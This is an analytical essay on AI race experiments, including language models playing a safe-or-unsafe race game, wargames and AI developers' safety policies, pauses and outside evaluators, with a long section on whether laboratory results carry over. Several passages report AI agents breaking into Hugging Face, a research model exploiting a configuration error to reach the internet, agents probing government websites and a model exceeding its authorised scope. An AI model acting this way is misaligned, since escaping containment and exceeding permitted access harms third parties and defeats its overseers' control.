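A researcher could turn Intelligence Rising into an experiment by giving players in a randomly chosen half of the games a reliable way to inspect each other's research. The experiment would need many games, because players in the same game influence one another, so each game counts as one observation however many people take part. Even with 43 games divided between the two versions, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than 40 percentage points in how often games ended badly.

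### Newer exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has run shorter exercises called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total of simulations in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a game in which players advised the American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone, so they stressed the need to identify the attacker quickly. The game is useful for planning a government's response, but the players were security officials reacting to a crisis, and nobody played the developer who had decided months earlier how thoroughly to test the agents.

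*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) focuses more on companies. It draws on observations from five RAND exercises, interviews and a literature review to examine how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of AI where governments are slow to act. Like Intelligence Rising, it can suggest options, but it can't measure how much safer any of them would make a company's decisions.

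Some simulations now use an AI system in place of a human player. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame at George Mason University, an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés. The attachés and outside experts on Russia judged how plausibly it had behaved, and their assessments agreed only in some areas. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in simulated nuclear crises. It likens GPT's optimism to human wishful thinking and Gemini's scheming to the conduct of real leaders. Such resemblances are hard to test. The AI race game allows a stricter comparison because hundreds of people have already played it.

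### Testing whether a model can follow the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the AI race game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on the study, which uses the payoffs and data from their experiment with human players. Before each move, the model receives a text with the round number, the maximum risk, and both players' progress and last moves. It answers Safe or Unsafe, and ordinary software updates the score.

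A model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues therefore began with an audit, the equivalent of a comprehension check for human participants. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 41 questions in various wordings and scored 685 answers:

| Type of question | What the model had to do | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of one round | Look up what a pair of moves earns | 100.0% |
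| Rule recall | State a rule of the game | 97.4% |
| Final scoring | Work out the result of a finished race | 53.3% |
| State reconstruction | Work out where the players stand | 37.0% |
| State transition | Update the situation after a new round | 22.2% |
| Expected payoff | Average earnings over the possible outcomes | 16.7% |

Suppose a company has taken 4 steps and its rival 5. If the company plays Unsafe and the rival plays Safe, the company moves to 5.5 and the rival to 6. Qwen2.5-7B could recite the rules for these moves almost perfectly but usually failed to apply them.

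The software gives the model the current score before every move, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it. But a player that can't predict the consequences of a move can't reliably weigh an immediate lead against a later setback. Its moves may still look sensible, so a researcher who saw only the moves would not notice the problem.

Giving the model verified calculations raised its accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%. Help with arithmetic may also change how a model plays. Pham and colleagues ran 30 races with the usual instructions and 30 with a card that listed the immediate consequences of each pair of moves. Unsafe play rose from 52.0% to 60.8% with the card, though the margins of error overlapped, and average earnings hardly changed.

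They also told the story of the race in eight different ways and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story changed the rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for Safe, but made no difference when Q did. A player who understood the game would have no reason to care which letter stood for Safe. However, the assignment of letters partly depended on the order of the races, and the model failed a comprehension test for this version, so the letters may not explain the whole difference. The result is still a reason not to treat a model's choices under a single set of labels as its general attitude to risk.

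The audit tested Qwen2.5-7B, which is not one of the seven models whose play Pham and colleagues compare with people's. Those seven include much newer and more capable models that may understand the race far better, but the paper reports no audit of them. Its advice to check a model's understanding before interpreting its choices therefore also applies to the paper's main comparison.

### Equal averages, different players

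Each of the seven models played 30 two-player races, ten at each level of maximum risk. Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people. They also trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from five facts, including the race position and the rival's last move, and measured how much the predictions relied on each fact:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Predictive weight of the rival's last move |
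|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% | 7% to 34% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move only weakly predicted its next choice. A researcher who used the model to forecast how people respond to retaliation would probably get the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did, but its rival's last move predicted its choices about as well as it predicted people's choices.

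These weights can mislead when a model's behaviour is very regular. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average, so it must also have chosen Safe nearly always at 60%. Its rival was a copy that behaved the same way, so the rival's last move reflected the level of risk. That move would have predicted the model's next move even if the model had ignored its rival. The figure for Sonnet 5 may mislead too, because its moves were almost as predictable.

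Opus 5's pattern is also the one that earns the most when both players always make the same choice. But Opus 5 was playing with a copy of itself, which is easier to coordinate with than the strangers the human participants faced. Pairing it with a different model or a person would show whether its restraint depends on having such a reliable partner.

An average doesn't show the order of moves or the reasons for them. If half of a group always chooses Safe and the other half always chooses Unsafe, the average is 50%. It is also about 50% if everyone alternates. A penalty for choosing Unsafe twice in a row would affect half of the first group and nobody in the second.

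Pham and colleagues compared whole sequences by recording both players' moves and the gap between them in each of the first five rounds. A program then grouped similar sequences without any strategy labels. It found eleven clusters and left 98 of the 760 sequences unassigned. People's sequences appeared in all eleven clusters, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three, all mostly Safe. All of Opus 5's sequences and 93% of Sonnet 5's fell into two.

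The paper's description of those two clusters is hard to reconcile with Opus 5's average. It describes both as beginning with two Safe moves. If Opus 5 always opened with Safe and chose Unsafe only at the lowest risk, its average over five rounds would be at most about 27%.

The comparison also favours people somewhat. There were 340 human sequences but only 60 from each model, so people had more chances to land in a rare cluster. A fairer test would repeatedly draw 60 people at random and count their clusters. GPT-5-nano would probably still look less diverse than people, because its play was extremely uniform. The claim that humans are more diverse is less convincing for GPT-5.4-nano, because more than half of its sequences were too unusual to fit any cluster.

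Human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, and among models the gap was about 20 points. The rules guarantee that winners choose Unsafe more often in a two-player race, because each Unsafe choice moves a company an extra half-step. Only the size of the gap could therefore have shown a difference between people and models.

### More rivals and assigned personalities

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 exploratory races with three, four or five copies of two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players.

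Comparing races with different numbers of players is not a good test of the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changes the payoffs. The companies share 4 units per round however many there are, so two Safe players earn 1 unit each after paying for precautions, but five each lose 0.2. The difference between GPT-5.4-nano's 54% in two-player races and its 83.7% in three-player races may also have little to do with the third player, because the larger races came from a separate set of pilots with no matching two-player version.

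For some of the larger races, Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt about the company executive's attitude to risk. GPT-5-nano then chose Unsafe at these rates:

| Executive's attitude to risk | When leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | When last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Fond of risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |

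With no description of the executive, the model took more risk when it was behind, as the title of the human study suggests. With a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed. Pham and colleagues sensibly don't conclude that being ahead made the model take more risk, since the leaders, as in the human data, include more players who were already inclined to choose Unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano's position had little effect on its choices. It chose Unsafe at most about 3% of the time with a cautious executive and over 99% of the time with a risk-loving one.

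Across the seven models tested with all six descriptions, changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points. Human participants' own attitudes to risk barely predicted their play, but the two results are not comparable, because the gamble participants chose measured an existing attitude, while the description in the prompt was an instruction about how to behave. A researcher could easily create a varied group of simulated executives by writing varied descriptions, but that variety would reflect the researcher's choices.

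### What model players can do for experimenters

Models are most useful before an experiment begins. In 3 of the audit's 41 cases, rewording a question changed whether Qwen2.5-7B answered it correctly. These three concerned a player's own accumulated risk, the rival's final result and what happens when the winner has a setback. Those rules may also confuse people, so a designer could explain them more carefully. Some of the errors will be specific to the model, so the designer would still need to test the new wording on a few human readers.

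Asking several models to work through sample races might also have caught two mistakes in the human experiment. The instructions gave the wrong race length, and there were conflicting accounts of what tied players lose in a setback. Researchers can also use simulated races to test the software and look for odd incentives, such as the reward for narrowly losing.

Models are much less reliable for predicting the results. Pham and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aher, Arriaga and Kalai in which language models reproduced the broad findings of three experiments on people. In a fourth, the models' answers were more accurate than people's. A researcher with a new design can't know in advance whether models will reproduce the results people would give. Running the same model thousands of times doesn't help, because it measures that model more precisely but adds no data about people.

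What a researcher expects to find can also depend on the choice of model. From the 60% to the 90% risk level, Unsafe play by Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72.3% to 53.9%, while Unsafe play by GPT-5-nano and by people barely changed. A researcher who had used Gemini to plan the human experiment would have expected a difference of 18 percentage points and calculated that about 28 people per treatment were enough to detect it.

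## What AI developers have been observed to do

AI companies also leave some direct evidence of how they make safety choices. They publish policies and announce pauses, and since October 2026 Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company. This evidence touches on four kinds of behaviour that researchers have studied in laboratories: copying a rival's unsafe choice, returning a rival's restraint, reacting to one's own accidents, and acting differently when ahead or behind. Most of it is about OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

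### Rules that mention rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards a model needs if it could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model with "High" capability needs them before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer produces such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

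OpenAI's clause is a conditional strategy, like the copying that Fernández Domingos and Han observed in the AI race game, but it limits how far a developer can lower its safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and a rival with a score of 3 released a dangerous model. OpenAI could lower its own score from 8 to 4, but not below the rival's. A rival with the same clause couldn't respond by lowering its safeguards further, because they would already be weaker than OpenAI's. If every developer followed such a clause, the more careful ones could lower their safeguards towards the level of the least careful, but none could use the clause to go below that level.

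The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one dangerous system is available, each additional one may add only a little danger, so several companies could each truthfully say that their contribution was small, even if the total was not.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the clause as a response to changes elsewhere in the industry, while Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled it out. The clause only gives permission, and the safeguard changes OpenAI announced in 2026 are not examples of its use because they were meant to make safeguards stricter. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also has to consider other companies' releases whenever it reviews safeguards, so a rival's conduct could matter even without the clause.

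According to The Decoder, the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition may explain the shorter reviews, but the framework gives a technical reason, that OpenAI was releasing improved models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements a company can't drop just because a rival has been careless.

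Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under that version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This makes a developer's restraint depend on its position in the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. But the people who write such policies may know the theory of racing, in which case the policy is not independent evidence for the theory. Anthropic may also have wanted to reassure investors, or concluded that a careful company does more good by leading the race than by staying out of it.

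Neither policy can show whether developers copy unsafe choices. To test that, a researcher would need to know when one company acted unsafely and have measurements of another company's safeguards from before and after that date.

### A pledge and the reply

On 12 September 2026, in the essay that called for a slower pace, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same pledge that day. He was probably replying to Amodei, given how quickly he followed.

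But both men had other reasons to welcome scrutiny. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models, and the details had alarmed the public. Seventeen days after the pledges, both companies signed the White House Accord, which also calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work with employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms for METR at Anthropic. The terms for Apollo come mainly from documents quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds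 Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must approve or know about substantive talks with staff |
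| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo needs formal confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff tell it |

The other three agreements are narrower in some respects. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

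Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, calling Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluators and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

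Anthropic has largely done what Amodei promised, while OpenAI has started something smaller than what Altman promised. The claim about Anthropic has better support than the companies' announcements. In November, METR published an estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff, that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An evaluator with only nominal access would have struggled to produce that figure, which was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace.

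METR and Redwood Research have also published weaknesses they found inside OpenAI's systems, but they did that review before the new agreements. The review is evidence that OpenAI sometimes lets outsiders inspect its systems, but not that it kept Altman's pledge.

The companies choose who inspects them, as in Gujarat before the audit reform. CNA also reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Nobody can fine a company for delivering less than its chief executive promised, but in models of voluntary safety commitments, companies usually keep their promises only if there is a penalty for breaking them.

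OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it might have signed similar agreements even if Amodei had written nothing. The episode therefore may not show restraint spreading, in weaker form, from one rival to another. ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the company put growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit can't have started the talks with evaluators, which had begun earlier, but the prospect of legal trouble may have helped.

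### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI paused several kinds of work in the months after the attack on Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some work in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it also paused internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model, until that work met stricter security controls. By 18 August it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold.

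Both the attack and OpenAI's own rules could explain these pauses. OpenAI's tests had suggested that Astra might have reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. The framework of April 2025 required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI might therefore have paused work on Astra even without the attack. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's statement that the changes were not solely a response to the attack.

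The rule also leaves OpenAI a good deal of control, because the company specifies the safeguards that end the halt. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, just as a model approached the highest threshold. It described the new safeguards as tougher, but a commitment to follow rules is weaker if the company can revise them when they become hard to follow.

In September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Press Trust of India dated the escape to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. The Associated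 Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to measure how strongly the company reacts to incidents in general if news agencies can't agree on which incident led to a pause.

OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is both a safety problem and a product defect, because a business that asks an agent to tidy one database doesn't want it to alter another. OpenAI could therefore have made the same decision for purely commercial reasons.

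The role-play studies suggest that people relax after a near miss. The attack on Hugging Face harmed another company, so it was not a near miss. The September escape is closer to one, and OpenAI responded by stopping work. The laboratory finding may still hold, because the escape came two months after a public disaster. Staff probably saw the escape as a second disaster that had almost happened, and seeing a near miss that way tends to make people more careful.

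Outsiders also hear mostly about the incidents that a company acts on. California's attorney general counts 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its models, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A researcher would want to know what staff did after each harmless incident, including whether they noticed it at the time. If staff paused after two incidents and carried on after the other 78, anyone who heard only about the pauses would be badly misled about how staff usually respond.

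After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had breached real systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic may have been reacting to its own breaches, following OpenAI's example or trying to protect its reputation, and any of these would explain a pause in August. Separating the explanations would require observing a company that had an incident when its rivals had not paused, and another that had no incident when its rivals had paused.

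Outsiders have independently confirmed very little of this conduct. The companies themselves reported the dates of the pauses and the amount of work stopped. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay. He added that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than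 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

If Anthropic keeps to this plan, it will have accepted a delay of at least six weeks in a field where Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's loss from the delay is harder to see than what a player loses by making a Safe move in the race game. The company went public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, especially in a company's second week of trading, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it doesn't support the assumption that they punish caution either.

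Anthropic may have had other motives. The same essay proposed laws that would require outside testing and control the pace of development, and a company asking for such laws is more persuasive if it has already slowed down. The security work may have been necessary anyway, because a thief who copied the new model would get much of the benefit of Anthropic's spending on it. At the end of November the delay was still mostly a promise, and its length will be clear only when training begins.

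A few hours later, OpenAI published a proposal by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI argued that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. The proposal resembles the voluntary agreements in Han and colleagues' models, but it doesn't specify who would enforce it.

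OpenAI also cited its September pause, which it said hurt it competitively. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company described this as the kind of choice it makes without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If so, developers often can't copy each other's safety choices as the players in the race game did, because they can't see them. They may instead respond to what they suspect a rival is doing.

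As a possible remedy, OpenAI proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and published its own models' scores. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

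### Leaders and followers

Companies near the front of the race tend to get better marks for safety than those behind them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C− in its AI Safety Index. Meta and xAI received Ds, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI received Fs. The order only roughly follows capability, since xAI was closer to the front than its grade suggests.

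*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. But the companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and 11 of them scored zero.

The companies differ in much more than position, so these rankings are not clear evidence that falling behind makes developers careless. The leading companies have more money for safety staff and more people to write reports. They also tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, so they have more precautions to take and more to publish. Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed, so a firm that protected its model weights well but did not disclose it would score badly. Chinese companies answer to a different government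 and may have less reason to publish the documents that Western graders look for. Both sets of scores also predate the incidents and pauses of 2026.

The race game and the weightlifting study followed the same people as their positions changed, whereas a comparison of Anthropic with DeepSeek looks at two different companies. For comparable evidence on AI developers, researchers would need to follow one company's safety work as it gained and lost the lead.

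Anthropic's six-week delay shows how hard it would be to use public information to test the idea that trailing companies take more risks. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival in November, the delay would have used up half its lead and would fit a company far enough ahead to be careful. If it was level or behind, the delay would count against the idea. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so outsiders don't know which was true.

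## How far the results carry over to AI developers

Public records can't show whether AI companies become less careful when a rival overtakes them, so any answer must rely partly on laboratory results. Economists have long disagreed about how far such results apply outside the laboratory.

### The dispute over laboratory evidence

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that people in experiments respond to more than money. In their model, a person's satisfaction with an action has a moral part and a financial part:

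*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

In the model, a person's choice depends on the value of the money an action brings and on the guilt or moral satisfaction that comes with it. Both depend on the stakes, and the moral part also depends on social norms and how closely other people are watching. Suppose skipping a safety test is worth 10 to an engineer, and guilt takes away 12 if a researcher is watching but only 6 if nobody is. The engineer would run the test in a laboratory experiment with a researcher watching, but skip it at work if nobody was watching.

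Levitt and List mainly worry that experiments make people look more considerate than they are. In one study they describe, participants could share $10 with a stranger. 46% gave at least $3 when the experimenter could tell who gave what, compared with 16% when the experimenter couldn't. Other studies have cast doubt on that result.

In a laboratory experiment by List, sports-card dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules let them hand over poor ones. When List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment, most of this generosity disappeared. Dealers there supplied high-quality cards only when a buyer could have the card checked and might come back.

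Armin Falk, who also ran the mouse experiment, and James Heckman reply in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences* (2009) that a card show is not a neutral sample of the real world either. They write an outcome as a function of all its causes, *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ). To learn what *X*₁ does, a researcher must change it and hold the others fixed, which is easiest in a laboratory. A field study measures the effect under the conditions of one setting. Neither kind of study is automatically the better guide to a third setting, and to apply the results there, a researcher needs a model of how the settings differ.

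This is a good answer to the claim that field evidence is always superior. It is less helpful for applying the AI race experiment, because nobody has a tested model of how an AI company differs from a pair of Prolific participants.

Colin Camerer also defended laboratory work, in a reply that Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) discuss at length in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*. He argued that an experiment meant to guide a policy has to resemble the setting where the policy would apply, but one meant to uncover general principles does not. He also compared estimates of loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains, and found that they differed about as much within each type of study as between laboratory and field studies. By Camerer's distinction, however, the AI race experiment has to meet the stricter standard, because Fernández Domingos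 and Han draw conclusions about policy from it.

Responding to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List say that researchers have run too few field experiments linking the laboratory to natural settings to draw strong conclusions. There seem to be no such experiments on AI developers' safety choices.

### The same people in games and outside them

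One way to test whether laboratory results carry over is to observe the same people inside and outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, for three sessions in one week. In the second session, participants played seven games about sharing money, trusting a partner and contributing to a common fund. After the third, each left with £30 in notes and coins and met a research assistant outside. Depending on the day, the assistant asked for help carrying two boxes, for the loan of a phone, or for a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

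Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared eight decisions in the games with behaviour in the five situations and with a combined measure of donations. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. It was a correlation of 0.54 between the money people sent in a trust game and their gifts to the children's charity, and the researchers consider it a fluke. Three of the eight decisions predicted participants' own reports of past good deeds, but none of those correlations was above 0.2.

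The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship in any single situation, because each involved only 44 to 73 people. With 50 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.4 or larger. In the first situation, 88% of people agreed to carry the boxes, which also left little variation to predict. The combined measure of donations is more informative because it covered 180 people. That is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2 with the decisions that everyone made, but the study found none.

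*On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion and adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which had mixed results. Studies that find a relationship are also easier to publish. Part of the difficulty is deciding which real situation a game should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) addresses this by using experts' perceptions of different field settings.

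The test measures whether people who are generous in games are also generous elsewhere, not whether a change in incentives has the same effect in both places. Suppose that, both in a game and at work, 30 of 100 engineers skip a safety test when they have no rival and 50 skip it when they do. The game would then correctly measure the effect of a rival, even if the engineers who skip the safety test in the game are not the ones who skip it at work. It just wouldn't show which engineers would skip it at work.

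The results of Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez are a strong reason not to use a game to choose a cautious chief executive. They are much weaker evidence about whether competition makes developers careless. None of the seven games involved a race or a dangerous technology, and the behaviour outside the games that they were compared with, such as carrying a box downstairs, is not much like delaying a product.

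### Mechanism, direction and size

People who apply an experiment to companies may be claiming that a mechanism exists (such as people taking risks because a rival did), that a change pushes behaviour in a particular direction, or that the effect is a particular size. Kessler and Vesterlund point out that critics of laboratory experiments mostly attack claims about size, while most experimenters only want to establish direction.

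In Falk and Heckman's notation, the size of an effect carries over to every setting only under strict conditions. The effect of *X*₁ must not depend on any of the other causes, and each extra unit of *X*₁ must have the same effect as the last. For the direction to carry over, *X*₁ only has to push the same way throughout, without the other causes reversing it. Here are some invented figures for how often developers skip a test:

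| Setting | Without a rival | With a rival | Effect of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory game | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Company that pays for all the harm it causes | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
| Company whose customers prefer the best-tested product | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

The effect in the second row has the same direction as in the first, but a different size. In the third row the direction differs too, because the pressure to win over careful customers outweighs any pressure to save time.

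One well-controlled experiment, preferably repeated by another team, can establish that a mechanism exists. The AI race experiment hasn't quite established that players copy their rivals, because each player's moves also influenced the rival's. Pairing people with a computer that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random, and telling them that it does, would remove this problem, though people may react less strongly to a computer.

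To support a claim about the direction of an effect, researchers would have to find the same effect in several designs, including some with the features most likely to reverse it, and among people who resemble the developers in question. Kessler and Vesterlund know of no evidence that the differences critics usually list between the laboratory and the outside world, such as scrutiny and low stakes, reverse a laboratory result. Yet they describe two results that did reverse. Charity auctions in which every bidder pays raised more money than other ways of fundraising in the laboratory, but less outside it, because people could stay away. Laboratory experiments also found that sealed bids earned sellers more than a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, while a field study found the opposite. A later laboratory study produced both results by changing how fast the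 price fell.

Kessler and Vesterlund treat these cases as experiments that left out an important feature of the decision, rather than as failures of laboratory methods. That seems right, and in the second case researchers also found the missing feature in a laboratory. But their view doesn't help anyone identify in advance which features the AI race game leaves out. One is the option to stay out of the game, which its players don't have either.

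Kessler and Vesterlund also argue that a hypothesis that fails in a controlled laboratory is unlikely to hold in a more complicated setting. It would go too far to conclude from this argument and the AI race experiment that developers don't care whether their risk is 60% or 90%. Players had at most two minutes for each decision, while a company can have its staff study a risk for weeks.

To support a claim about the size of an effect among AI developers, researchers would need people, stakes and decisions very close to the real ones, or a model checked against data from companies. No experiment on AI races comes near this. Effect sizes vary so much with experimental design that it is unsafe to use the size found in a single game even to predict the results of another game.

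### From two players to a company

Each difference between the game and a company can change how often people choose the unsafe option, how strongly they respond to a rival, or both. If a difference changes the rate of unsafe choices by the same amount with and without a rival, it does not distort the measured effect of the rival.

Players in the game compete for a £2 prize. Multiplying every payoff by a million wouldn't change the best strategy for a player who cares only about average earnings, but it might change how much weight people give to their consciences. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which raising the sum to be shared from $10 to $100 cut the typical share given away from 40% to 20%, although another found no change between $10 and $40. Falk and Heckman mention one in which people still returned favours when the stakes equalled three months' income. The game may therefore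 understate the risks taken by a start-up that would close if it lost the race. It may also overstate the risks taken by a company with a profitable business to protect, since a player can lose only what they have earned in the race.

An Unsafe choice in the game endangers only the player's own money. If an AI developer's unsafe choice would mostly harm the public, a selfish company has less reason to be cautious than the players did, so the game understates how much risk the company would take. But managers who care about strangers would have a reason for caution that the players lacked.

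In the experiments, a single anonymous player represents each developer. A real chief executive answers to a board and investors, who may demand speed, and needs staff, who may object, resign or talk to journalists. Those pressures could make real developers more or less cautious than the players. Anonymity more clearly makes restraint look harder than it is. Levitt and List note that strangers who can't talk may cooperate less than people with a relationship, and the heads of AI companies know one another and can make public promises.

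**Known odds and a single rival.** Players see their exact risk on the screen, but developers disagree about theirs. This disagreement matters more when there are more developers. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 30%, each developer is equally likely to estimate it independently at 10% or 50%, and each goes ahead if its estimate is below 20%. A single developer goes ahead half the time. With five developers, at least one goes ahead 97% of the time, and any that does has underestimated the danger. A two-player game with known odds will understate this problem.

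A company with more rivals is also provoked more often. If each rival makes an unsafe choice in 10% of rounds, and a company answers any such choice with one of its own, it will retaliate 10% of the time with one rival and 41% of the time with five. However, companies often can't see one another's safety decisions, so in that respect the game probably overstates how much they would copy each other.

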